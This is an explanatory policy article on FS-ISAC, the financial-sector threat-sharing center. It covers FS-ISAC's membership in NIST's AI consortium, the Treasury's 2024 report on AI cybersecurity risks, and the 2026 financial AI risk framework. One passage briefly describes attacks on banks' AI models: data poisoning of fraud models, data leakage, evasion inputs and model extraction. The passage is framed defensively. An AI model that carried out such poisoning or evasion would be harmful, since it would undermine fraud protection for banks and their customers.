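# FS-ISAC in the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium and US AI Policy

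## What FS-ISAC is and who makes AI policy for US finance

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a member-funded non-profit through which banks, insurers and other financial firms warn each other about cyberattacks. It is based in Reston, Virginia, and has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

FS-ISAC also plays a small part in US policy on artificial intelligence. Since February 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, has listed it in the consortium of outside organizations that works with NIST on measuring AI. In March 2024 the US Treasury named it among the outside participants in a report on the cybersecurity risks of AI in finance. Neither role lets FS-ISAC make rules. By 2026, though, AI models could find and exploit software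 flaws, and officials had become more interested in FS-ISAC because it passes warnings between banks.

### Why the government wanted such centers

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, collects reports of threats from companies in one industry, analyzes them and shares the results with the others. The idea goes back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998). President Bill Clinton worried that banking, power, telecommunications and transport depended on linked computer systems, and that attackers would target private companies as readily as government offices. He reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market", and told his officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of these systems to design and create a center themselves. He suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model. The center would have technical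 expertise and keep statistics, but would not regulate or police anyone.

Clinton wrote of a single center for the private sector, but industries built their own, starting with finance. Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers launched FS-ISAC in October 1999, according to Security Boulevard's *FS-ISAC at Twenty*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the ISACs also began covering physical threats.

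Banks benefit from sharing information about attacks because criminals who try a trick on one bank will probably try it on the next, and the first bank has evidence the second one needs. But the first bank has reasons to keep quiet, since news of an attack can frighten customers, attract regulators and help competitors. Much of FS-ISAC's rulebook deals with these concerns.

### Who belongs and who pays

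Banks, credit unions, insurers, exchanges, payment companies, investment firms and other regulated financial firms can join FS-ISAC, as can their trade associations. Security vendors take part under a separate agreement, with less access. A US community bank or credit union with under $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only the alerts that FS-ISAC considers critical to the whole sector.

FS-ISAC had revenue of $50.9 million in 2024, up from $4.1 million in 2011, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*. Almost 98% of the 2024 revenue came from "program services", a category that does not separate membership dues from other income such as event fees, and none came from contributions. FS-ISAC bases dues on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges by factors such as assets, revenue and clearing customers, according to its *A Global Community Protecting the Global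 Economy* (2023).

Voting rights also depend on size. Only the top five of nine membership tiers elect the board, according to the copy of the 2024 filing in Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*. Firms in lower tiers can serve on the board but cannot vote in its elections. So when FS-ISAC speaks about AI on behalf of "the sector", it does so under a board that the larger institutions chose. Valerie Abend, chief executive since September 2025, made emerging technologies, including AI, one of four priorities in the strategy that FS-ISAC (2026) announced in March 2026. The other three are supply chains, geopolitics and fraud.

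### How a threat report travels

Suppose a bank finds emails in its employees' inboxes that install malicious software. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* let the bank choose whether to report them. If it does, an analyst at the bank typically enters the report in SHARE, FS-ISAC's intelligence application, and attaches a label that sets how widely the information may be shared.

Software checks that the submission comes from a member. It then extracts the "indicators of compromise", technical traces that another firm could use to recognize the same attack, such as the sender's address or the digital fingerprint of the malicious file, and compares them with earlier reports and outside databases. Analysts in FS-ISAC's Global Intelligence Office assess the submission and prepare an alert that describes the threat, rates its severity and recommends what to do.

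FS-ISAC sends the alert without the bank's name unless the bank has explicitly agreed to let FS-ISAC use it. Which members receive the alert can depend on their tier, region and interest group. At a second bank, someone may read the alert in SHARE, or the bank's security systems may pick up the indicators from an automated feed. The second bank then searches its inboxes for the same e-mails. If it finds a new variant, it can report it to FS-ISAC, and the process starts again.

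North Korean IT workers have been applying for jobs at Western companies under false identities. According to the 2025 review, two FS-ISAC reports on the practice helped one member spot someone who had applied for 12 developer and engineering roles at the firm. This account is FS-ISAC's own publicity and doesn't name the firm, so outsiders cannot check it. Banks are willing to report because they stay anonymous, but this makes the results hard to evaluate.

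The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a system in wide use in cybersecurity. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* gives four:

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP Red | Only the audience that the source specified |
| TLP Amber | Staff of the recipient firm who need to know, and service providers under a contractual duty of confidentiality |
| TLP Green | Also other members, peers, and trusted government and infrastructure partners, but not through public channels |
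| TLP White | Anyone, subject to copyright |

If the bank chooses no label, Amber applies. FS-ISAC also promises never to pass a member's information to government partners without explicit permission from whoever supplied it. But a court or an agency can subpoena confidential material, in which case the rules call for advance notice where the law allows it.

The public record of FS-ISAC's part in AI policy therefore consists almost entirely of White material. FS-ISAC released more than 20 publications to the public in 2025. Most of what members told each other about AI-enabled attacks that year is Amber or Red, so a thin public record is weak evidence that little happened.

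### What FS-ISAC is not

FS-ISAC is not a regulator and cannot examine or fine banks. It keeps regulators out of its members' channels, except for authorized staff with a specific need, such as protecting their own agency's networks. FS-ISAC's *The Central Bank and Regulator Supervisor Forum (CERES)* describes a separate forum for central banks and supervisors.

FS-ISAC works closely with several government agencies but is not one itself. It keeps two liaisons at the operations center of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. They help bring US government reporting to FS-ISAC's members. FS-ISAC has similar arrangements with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and with Europol.

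FS-ISAC exists to share threat information, while the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, exist in good part to press their members' views on Congress and regulators. But FS-ISAC's tax status also permits lobbying, because it is registered as a business league, the category that covers chambers of commerce. Its 2024 filing shows no fees to outside lobbyists, though this does not rule out lobbying by its own staff. A clearer difference is in its antitrust rules, which bar staff, members and committees from using FS-ISAC forums to recommend that members jointly adopt or boycott a vendor's product. FS-ISAC can still advise banks on how to assess an AI supplier.

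FS-ISAC is most easily confused with the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), through which the industry coordinates security policy with the government. The FSSCC's *Charter* of March 2015 makes the council the "primary private sector policy coordination and planning entity" for the sector. CISA's *Financial Services Sector* lists FS-ISAC as a member, alongside the two lobbying associations and dozens of large firms. In 2022, FS-ISAC also called itself the council's "operational arm", sat on its management committee and supplied senior staff as the council's executive director and deputy director. The council is meant to handle policy and FS-ISAC to handle threats, but the same people have sometimes done both. Even so, a paper from the council is the council's own, and FS-ISAC's membership alone does not show that it wrote any of it.

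The council also needs a legal exemption to speak candidly with officials in closed meetings, because US law generally requires federal advisory committees to meet openly. An arrangement called CIPAC provided one until March 2025, when Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem abolished it. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, some industries then cooperated less with the government; oil and gas companies, for instance, stopped sharing their cyber working group's findings with it. CyberScoop reported that the department has since created a successor, ANCHOR-CI, which has its own exemption.

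### Who can bind a bank

The Treasury is the "sector risk management agency" for finance, the department that works with the industry on its security. President Clinton had already given it the lead for banking in 1998. The U.S. Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* lists information sharing, help with incidents and emergency preparedness among its duties. In this role the Treasury convenes and advises, and its advice on AI is not binding on banks.

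The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks) can write regulations, send in examiners and impose penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the state insurance regulators have comparable powers over the firms they oversee. These regulators have mostly not used their powers to write rules specifically for AI. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) explains that they generally avoid rules for particular technologies and apply their existing requirements on information security, outside suppliers and risk management to AI as well. Some of those requirements are regulations. Others, such as the guidance on checking banks' mathematical models, lack the force of law, but banks that expect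 to be examined have good reason to follow them.

The regulators coordinate in the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC). It has 18 federal and state members, and a Treasury assistant secretary chairs it. FBIIC staff meet monthly on operational matters, including cybersecurity, and agency heads meet three times a year to set direction. The individual agencies keep the power to bind banks.

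NIST can only advise. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems, though a regulator or a customer's contract could make parts of it compulsory. CISA also mostly offers banks warnings and recommendations, but in 2022 Congress instructed it to write a rule requiring critical industries to report incidents.

### Two presidents' AI policies

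In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Joe Biden asked NIST for guidelines on developing and testing AI safely, including a companion to its existing framework that would cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). He also gave the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on "best practices for financial institutions to manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks". President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, after the Treasury had published its report. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he ordered a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order and asked for a plan to secure American leadership in AI.

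The resulting AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, favors faster adoption and lighter regulation. It consists of recommendations to federal agencies, including one to create an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security that would share AI-related threat information across industries. The Treasury released separate AI resources for the financial sector in February 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Issues AI Lexicon, Risk Framework for Financial Sector* links them to the plan. The orders and the plan give instructions or advice to federal agencies and affect banks only through what those agencies then do.

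### Four ways of taking part

An organization without legal power can still take part in this policy, in four main ways.

A **member** joins a standing group that an agency has set up and accepts the group's terms, which usually require it to contribute expertise, staff time or data. It may get to discuss work early, while the work is still easy to change. The agency decides what to publish, and the membership list doesn't show how much each member did.

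A **consulted participant** answers an agency's questions in an interview or in written comments, and has no further obligations. It can have considerable influence if officials know little about the subject, but that influence ends with the consultation, and officials may ignore everything it told them.

An **author of guidance** writes and publishes its own advice. It doesn't need any agency's permission, and it is responsible for the quality of the work. It has the most control over the wording but can't enforce it. Firms follow the guidance if they find it useful, unless a regulator or a contract later requires them to.

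An **information channel** carries warnings between firms, or between firms and the government. It has to protect its sources, follow the sharing labels and work quickly. It affects what banks and officials know and how soon they know it, which can matter a good deal during an attack, but it has no part in deciding how officials use the information.

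## Membership of the NIST AI consortium

FS-ISAC has belonged to NIST's AI consortium from the start. NIST included it in the first member list, dated February 7, 2024, and still listed it in the October 20, 2026 update, though with its short name misprinted as "FX-ISAC, Inc." beside the correct full name.

Those two entries are most of the direct public evidence about the membership. Outsiders must infer anything more from the terms all members accepted and the little NIST has published about the group's work.

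### What joining involved

NIST announced the consortium on November 2, 2023, three days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) explained that putting the agency's AI Risk Management Framework into practice would require better ways to evaluate AI systems, and invited companies, universities and non-profits to help develop them.

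Each applicant sent a letter of interest describing its intended role, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST selected from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. More than 600 letters had arrived by January 15, 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and on February 8 NIST announced a consortium of just over 200 members. A place on the first list therefore shows that an organization sent a complete letter early, not that NIST considered it one of the 200 most important in AI.

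Successful applicants signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside organizations do research together. VentureBeat reported that they also paid $1,000 a year. That is very little for FS-ISAC, so the main burden of membership would be staff time.

NIST expected members to offer technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas, including AI governance, fairness and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also asked them for models, data, products, support for the consortium's infrastructure, and space for visiting researchers and workshops.

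FS-ISAC's most obvious contribution would be its knowledge of attacks on financial firms, but it would have had trouble sharing much of this with the consortium. NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and the members included AI developers, security vendors and advocacy groups. FS-ISAC's analysts could explain in general terms how criminals use AI against banks, but under its own rules FS-ISAC would need the banks' permission to share the underlying reports.

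NIST screens applicants for membership, but it states that it doesn't evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used there. It has announced no voting rights for members. It issues guidance in its own name, and it warned applicants that it might not use everything they submitted. The published terms require members to contribute and cooperate, but not to adopt the results. Belonging to FS-ISAC doesn't oblige a bank to adopt them either.

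### The work under the AI Safety Institute

NIST placed the consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit for testing advanced AI and writing guidance on it. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, called the consortium "a critical pillar" of the institute in Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium*, and said it would bring the institute's research to a wider community. Its members worked in five areas:

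- **Generative AI risk management**, building on NIST's existing framework.
- **Synthetic content**, including watermarks and other ways to tell whether an image, recording or document is authentic.
- **Evaluations**, meaning tests of what a model can do, especially anything harmful.
- **Red-teaming**, where the aim was to develop sound methods and teach them.
- **Model safety and security**, including secure ways to develop generative AI.

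Synthetic content probably mattered most to FS-ISAC's members, since a criminal with a cloned voice can pose as a customer or a chief executive. FS-ISAC publishes its own guidance on deepfakes. Red-teaming and model security were also close to bank security staff's daily work.

The consortium had more than 290 members by December 7, 2024, when it first met in person, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work members presented there. The first was a template for organizations to report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of generative AI. The second was about testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and the third was about safeguards against the misuse of models that companies offer as a service. NIST did not identify the presenters or publish a list of which members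 had worked on each project.

### Dropping "safety"

The institute changed first, in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. Some supporters of AI safety work were relieved that it had survived. MacKenzie described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

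NIST had expected to take applications from new consortium members again in 2025, but it did not reopen applications until May 29, 2026, when it also renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) described the research as ongoing. Two months later, NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests a long lull.

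NIST said the new name reflected broader goals. The consortium would continue some of its earlier work while concentrating on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. NIST presented this as a way to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan and his January 2025 executive order. The National (2026) attributed the change to party politics, noting that the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI innovation".

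FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* was more critical. It called the renaming part of a continuing move away from safety and complained that outsiders couldn't tell what the consortium had been doing, because NIST had shared no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly overstated, since NIST did share a short account of the Maryland meeting. But the complaint is fair in substance, because an account of one meeting is very little for a group of nearly 300 organizations.

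The expertise NIST seeks for the consortium has changed, as well as the name. As of its October 2026 update, the application page no longer lists safety, fairness, red-teaming, or trustworthy and responsible AI. NIST has added one item, security vulnerabilities, which is close to FS-ISAC's specialty.

The same page invites applicants to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, so in current federal documents the phrase also covers ordinary AI. The former AI Safety Institute has changed its name again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. It still tests models for cyberattack, biological weapon and chemical weapon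 risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

### The six task groups

The reorganized consortium has six task groups. NIST hasn't said which ones should interest banks, so the last column of this table is an inference from the groups' tasks.

| Task group | Its task | Likely use to a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Write early drafts of standards for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose | High: a common way to test AI systems before using them |
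| Documentation cards | Produce templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | High: comparable information from different suppliers |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Indirect, through better tests later |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Support a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for a NIST program called ARIA | Moderate, if the toolkit suits financial uses |
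| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations (BENGAL) | Work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | Moderate: banks face the same problems, but the group's goal is better intelligence analysis |
| Chemical and biological security | Share ways of measuring AI's relevance to chemical and biological security | Low |

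The first two groups matter most because banks buy much of their AI from other companies, and regulators already expect banks to manage the risks that suppliers bring. A bank that wants to use a supplier's model to screen transactions needs to know what data went into it, how well it performs and where it fails. Each supplier can answer in its own way. A standard template would make the answers easier to compare, and a standard test would let the bank check them. The testing group's output could also be used more widely, since NIST plans to submit its "zero drafts" to the private organizations that write formal standards, though those organizations could change or drop them.

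None of the six groups is devoted to fraud, deepfakes or sharing threat information. Synthetic content and red-teaming were separate areas of work in 2024 but no longer have their own groups. The consortium's program therefore looks less relevant to FS-ISAC than it did when FS-ISAC joined, even though AI-enabled attacks have become a much bigger problem for its members. The BENGAL group's work on attacks against language models is probably the closest match.

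### The other financial members

FS-ISAC was one of about 16 financial organizations on the first list, and 11 of them remained in October 2026.

| Type | On both lists | Only on the 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Regions Bank | Bank of America, U.S. Bank, Wells Fargo, Wintrust |
| Payment and investment firms | Mastercard, Vanguard | Visa |
| Industry and professional bodies | Bank Policy Institute, Cyber Risk Institute, EDM Council, FS-ISAC, Institute of International Finance, Society of Actuaries Research Institute | None |

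NIST could also hear from other financial organizations. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup could describe how a large bank uses AI, and the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Finance could argue the industry's position on policy. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry non-profit, later helped adapt NIST's AI framework for financial firms. FS-ISAC specialized in attacks, but it was not the only member with that expertise. The security firm CrowdStrike was a member from the start, and CISA is on the 2026 list.

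The five financial firms disappeared from the list as the whole membership shrank, from more than 290 at the end of 2024 to about 190 entries in October 2026. Accenture, Hugging Face (which hosts open AI models) and Stanford's AI centers disappeared as well. The lists do not by themselves show that banks were protesting against the new direction. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms, and a firm could have refused, let its agreement lapse earlier, or not finished the paperwork. The five firms do not appear to have explained their absence publicly.

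The industry and professional bodies all stayed. FS-ISAC therefore probably signed the amendment, although NIST doesn't state that everyone on the list has signed. The misprint may come from that process, since in July 2026 NIST was telling members how to correct misspelled names in their draft amendments.

### What FS-ISAC did there

No public statement by FS-ISAC about its membership has been found. Its AI page promotes the publications of its AI Risk Working Group, which is separate from the consortium. NIST's lists name only organizations, so they don't show whom FS-ISAC sent, if anyone, or which groups it joined.

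Other members said more in public about joining than FS-ISAC did. When the consortium launched, the Institute of International Finance issued a press release in which Jessica Renier, its head of digital finance, looked forward to the work (IIF, 2024). The institute counts advocacy as part of its mission, so it had more reason than FS-ISAC to publicize its membership. The press release shows only that the institute joined, which the member list already showed.

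FS-ISAC's silence since the middle of 2026 means even less, because the amended agreement limits members' comments about the consortium to a fixed statement that they are collaborating with NIST on measurement. Members can repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST any opinion article for clearance. These terms can't explain why FS-ISAC said nothing in 2024, when the Institute of International Finance was free to quote its own executive.

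The record is consistent with an FS-ISAC analyst joining calls every month or with FS-ISAC doing nothing after it signed. A small role seems more likely, because FS-ISAC publicizes its other work on AI and would probably have mentioned a leading part in a federal project during the two years before the new terms arrived. The lack of any such mention is weak evidence, though, because NIST credited no member by name, even for the work presented in Maryland. FS-ISAC could also have sent NIST comments on draft guidance, but NIST takes those from anyone, so they wouldn't show that FS-ISAC had worked inside the consortium.

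FS-ISAC's consortium agreement could show whether it has people working in the consortium. Under the rules NIST published in July 2026, a member's agreement must name every person who takes part on its behalf, including anyone who helps informally or for a short time. A journalist or researcher could request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, though NIST might black out the names.

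## The Treasury's 2024 report and what followed from it

The Treasury documented its 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity more fully than NIST has documented its consortium. It explained how it gathered its evidence, named the organizations it spoke to and listed its planned next steps. FS-ISAC's part in the report was small but can be described fairly precisely.

### How the Treasury gathered its evidence

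The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) released the report on March 27, 2024, one day before the 150-day deadline in President Biden's executive order. That schedule left little time for a formal survey or a public call for comments, and officials relied mainly on 42 interviews from late 2023.

The Cloud Executive Steering Group and committees of the FSSCC, the industry's policy council, helped with these meetings. The Treasury had launched the steering group, a partnership chaired by financial-sector leaders, in May 2023 to address banks' use of cloud computing. The FSSCC's research committee also organized its own discussions that fall, invited Treasury officials to join, and wrote a paper that the Treasury reprinted as an annex.

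The U.S. Treasury warned that its observations reflected the participants' "perception of the state of AI" and were not an authoritative assessment of how firms used AI. Its statement that most firms were cautious about generative AI therefore means that most of the firms it interviewed described themselves as cautious. The Treasury doesn't mention checking what the firms said.

A second annex lists 42 external participants. By a rough count, 16 are banks, credit unions and investment firms, 14 are technology companies and consultancies, and six are industry bodies. The rest are Mastercard, the clearing company DTCC, Moody's, the research non-profit FinRegLab, NIST, and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. Four community banks and a credit union represented small institutions, but the list includes no consumer group.

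### FS-ISAC's part

FS-ISAC is one of the 42 names. There were also 42 interviews, so it probably gave one, but the Treasury didn't match names to interviews or publish what anyone said.

The Treasury report's summary also cites FS-ISAC as an example of a well-established channel for sharing cyberthreat information, and a later passage says such sharing has matured, "especially through the FS-ISAC". Much of the Treasury's evidence came from the industry that funds FS-ISAC, so this praise isn't an independent evaluation.

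The Treasury expected banks to depend more and more on AI suppliers. In a section on buying AI, it told them that FS-ISAC's new guide and tool for assessing suppliers of generative AI "may be helpful", and cited *Financial Services and AI* (2024), a short FS-ISAC paper that introduces them. This mild recommendation is the clearest sign of FS-ISAC's influence on the report.

Finally, the Treasury promised to work with the financial sector, "including the ABA and FS-ISAC", on sharing more of its own fraud data. (The ABA is the American Bankers Association.)

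The Treasury did not name FS-ISAC as an author. The annexed industry paper belongs to the FSSCC, and it doesn't identify individual contributors.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

Some bankers the Treasury interviewed expected generative AI to help attackers before it helped defenders. Experienced criminals could write and modify malicious software faster, and beginners could attempt attacks that had been too difficult for them. Criminals could also use AI to search a bank's systems for flaws, then exploit one before the bank could fix it.

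In late 2023 this last danger was mostly a prediction. Most of the bankers said successful attacks had so far relied on tricking or impersonating people. The Treasury cited a case in Hong Kong, where fraudsters reportedly posed as a company's chief financial officer and got an employee to transfer $25 million. Many interviewees thought banks could manage most AI-related risks much as they manage other computer risks.

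Banks' own AI systems can also become targets, and the Treasury described four kinds of attack:

- **Data poisoning:** an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, or the model itself. A criminal who could relabel past thefts as honest payments might teach a fraud model to let similar thefts through.
- **Data leakage:** an attacker questions a finished model repeatedly to recover confidential information.
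- **Evasion:** an attacker designs an input to get the wrong answer, such as a payment request that a fraud model will pass.
- **Model extraction:** an attacker uses a model's answers to build a working copy of it.

The Treasury considered AI more vulnerable than traditional software to attacks on data, because an AI system depends on its training and test data. It advised firms to protect this data as carefully as other sensitive data, even though they might have regarded it as low-risk in the past.

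### Why small banks lose out on fraud

One large firm told the Treasury that it had cut fraud by an estimated 50% with AI models trained entirely on its own historical data. The Treasury did not name the firm or explain how the estimate was made, and the figure does not account for how often the models blocked honest customers. Still, the example illustrates why small banks, which have less data of their own, are at a disadvantage.

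A fraud model learns by comparing past frauds with ordinary transactions. A bank with tens of millions of customers has many examples of each kind of fraud and quickly collects examples of new kinds. A bank with 20,000 customers might see the same scam twice in a year, which gives a model too few examples to learn much from, however good the bank's engineers are.

A small firm probably can't hire AI specialists. One firm had about 400 people working on AI for fraud prevention, while small firms said they lacked the staff and computing resources to build models at all. They rely on outside suppliers, especially "core providers", the companies that run a bank's basic systems for deposits, loans and payments. Some small institutions had trouble getting even their own data from these providers.

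The Treasury also expected criminals who could no longer defraud well-defended large banks to move on to smaller banks with weaker defenses.

Banks could narrow the gap by pooling their fraud data, but they shared little of it. The Treasury contrasted this with the sharing of cyberthreat information through FS-ISAC. Fraud data raises more privacy concerns because a useful record may include a customer's transaction history, while the digital fingerprint of a malicious file reveals nothing about a bank's customers. A model also needs a great many fraud records, whereas a single alert about a malicious file can protect another bank. So FS-ISAC could not simply add fraud data to its existing alerts.

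The Treasury pointed to a data exchange that the ABA was developing and suggested that the government's own fraud records could help. The Treasury's payments bureau had recovered more than $375 million in fiscal year 2023 after it began using AI to detect fraud. Later Treasury publications don't report what came of the promise to work with the ABA and FS-ISAC.

### The wider consultation of 2024

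On June 12, 2024, the Treasury asked the public about AI in finance more broadly, including its effects on consumers. It received 103 letters in two months. *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (Jensen and Laxton, 2024), a report led by two Treasury advisors, summarized the letters that December. The report doesn't list the senders or mention FS-ISAC, so it is unclear whether FS-ISAC wrote one of the letters.

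Many respondents supported ideas from the March report. They wanted common definitions and a version of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST and the Treasury would adapt for finance. They also complained that they didn't know whether following NIST's framework would satisfy their regulators. Some suggested that the Treasury collect and distribute data on suspicious transactions to improve fraud models, so the data gap evidently remained.

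In March the Treasury planned to adapt NIST's framework through a financial working group inside the NIST consortium. No such group appears among the consortium's five areas of work in 2024 or its six task groups in 2026. By December, the Treasury was also setting up an "AI Executive Steering Group" with the FSSCC and the regulators' committee, the FBIIC.

### Six resources from an industry and government group

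In February 2026 the Treasury announced that the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group (AIEOG), which had the same two partners, had finished its work. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) traced the group to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which the Treasury also cited, but the group's resources closely match the proposals of March 2024. Much of the Treasury's program seems to have survived with a new justification, even though President Trump had revoked the order behind the 2024 report.

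| Subject in the March 2024 report | Resource in 2026 | Organizations credited besides the AIEOG |
|---|---|---|
| A common AI vocabulary | AI Lexicon (February) | None |
| A financial version of NIST's framework | Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (February) | Cyber Risk Institute |
| "Nutrition labels" for data | Data Nutrition Labeling paper and video (March) | FSSCC workstream, PNC |
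| Explaining AI outputs | Paper on explainability in finance (March) | None |
| Digital identity | Two papers on AI attacks against identity checks (March) | ABA |
| Fraud | Paper on AI-enhanced fraud (March) | ABA |

The Treasury had promised all six resources for February. The FSSCC released the last four in March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). The resources match the 2024 report least closely on fraud. The new paper usefully describes attacks and advises firms on training, controls and responding to deepfakes, but a small bank still needs other banks' data to train a model.

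The Lexicon collects definitions from existing standards, government documents and academic work. It addresses the disagreement among interview participants over what "artificial intelligence" meant. Its use is optional, and regulators won't use it to interpret rules or contracts, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

FS-ISAC has no credited role in any of the six. American Banker mentioned it only as a member of the FSSCC and as a publisher of earlier papers on AI. Its staff could have contributed without credit. More than 130 experts worked on the two identity papers alone, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*.

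### How the financial framework works

NIST's original framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. They are general enough for a hospital or a car maker to use. In 2023 many bankers told the Treasury that they had adopted these core elements but found it hard to turn them into practical policies for generative AI.

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) lists 230 "control objectives", each describing something a firm should have in place. One is a central inventory of the firm's AI systems. Others cover human oversight, checks on how suppliers handle data, and a way to shut down a system that performs inconsistently.

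A firm starts with a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. Its answers place it in one of four stages, and the stage determines how many objectives apply. The totals below come from FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook*.

| Adoption stage | Control objectives | Added since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21 | – |
| Minimal | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | 230 | 37 |

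The firm then finds its objectives in a matrix and uses a guidebook to put them into practice. A reference guide of more than 400 pages gives examples of evidence a firm could show auditors and supervisors, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* explains.

Because the objectives are staged, most of them don't apply to a bank that has barely started using AI. But the steepest increase comes at the first step, where the number of objectives grows sixfold. And because the stage depends on a firm's use of AI, a small bank that buys many AI products could face almost as many objectives as a large one, with far fewer people to work on them. This fits poorly with the Treasury's statement that it designed the AIEOG's resources particularly for small and mid-sized institutions.

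No bank has to use the framework, as Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) pointed out. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) called it "soft law" and expected it to influence examinations, audits and contracts even if no regulator formally adopts it. That seems likely, because when an examiner asks how a bank controls its AI, a bank that has followed the framework can cite it, while other banks must explain what they did instead. American Banker has already described the framework as "mandating" certain controls. That is legally wrong, but banks may come to treat those controls as mandatory.

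### Did the industry write its own guidance?

Banks, their suppliers and their trade associations provided most of the evidence for the 2024 report and helped write the resources that followed, so a critic could reasonably suspect that the results favor them.

Some evidence supports this. The Treasury left consumer protection and discrimination largely outside the scope of the March report. Every participant told it that existing regulation allowed "prudent innovation", as one would expect from regulated firms. In its annexed paper, the FSSCC asked regulators to concentrate on firms' overall risk management and warned against "overly restrictive oversight". In 2026 the ABA, which lobbies for banks, co-wrote recommendations for policymakers as part of the identity resources.

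The Treasury's position is that firms need usable tools and that people who run banks know what is usable. It described its aim as "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements" in *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*. Derek Theurer, then performing the duties of deputy secretary, argued in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* that the tools would help protect consumers as well as support innovation.

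This is a good answer for cyberattacks, because banks see the attacks, outsiders mostly don't, and customers want the bank to stop them as much as the bank does. The Treasury also did not simply repeat what the industry told it. It took no position on whether regulation had gaps, and although it had interviewed many AI suppliers, it gave banks a list of demanding questions to ask suppliers. Its findings on fraud highlighted the weakness of small banks, which had only five representatives among the participants.

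The answer is weaker where a bank's interests differ from its customers', as in fraud detection. The bank may lose money if a model misses a fraud, but an honest customer may lose access to an account if the model wrongly flags them. According to Jensen and Laxton, one respondent to the 2024 consultation said that imprecise AI models had already led banks to close more accounts improperly, and that banks had no appeals process and no duty to return frozen funds promptly. Sharing fraud data could spread such a mistake from one bank to many. The March report discusses privacy and possible bias in fraud data, but not what happens to a customer whom a model wrongly flags.

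Other respondents wanted firms to get customers' consent before collecting their data, or regulators to approve AI systems before customers used them. Financial firms and consumer groups both wrote letters, and respondents disagreed on many of these points. The Treasury had also asked broader questions than in 2023, so the wider range of answers doesn't by itself prove that the earlier interviews were skewed. But those interviews didn't include consumer groups, so the groups could hardly have influenced them.

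Existing consumer law still applies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told the Treasury that fair-lending rules cover a lender's decisions whatever technology the lender uses. A voluntary framework can help a bank obey those rules, but customers gain no new rights if the bank ignores the framework.

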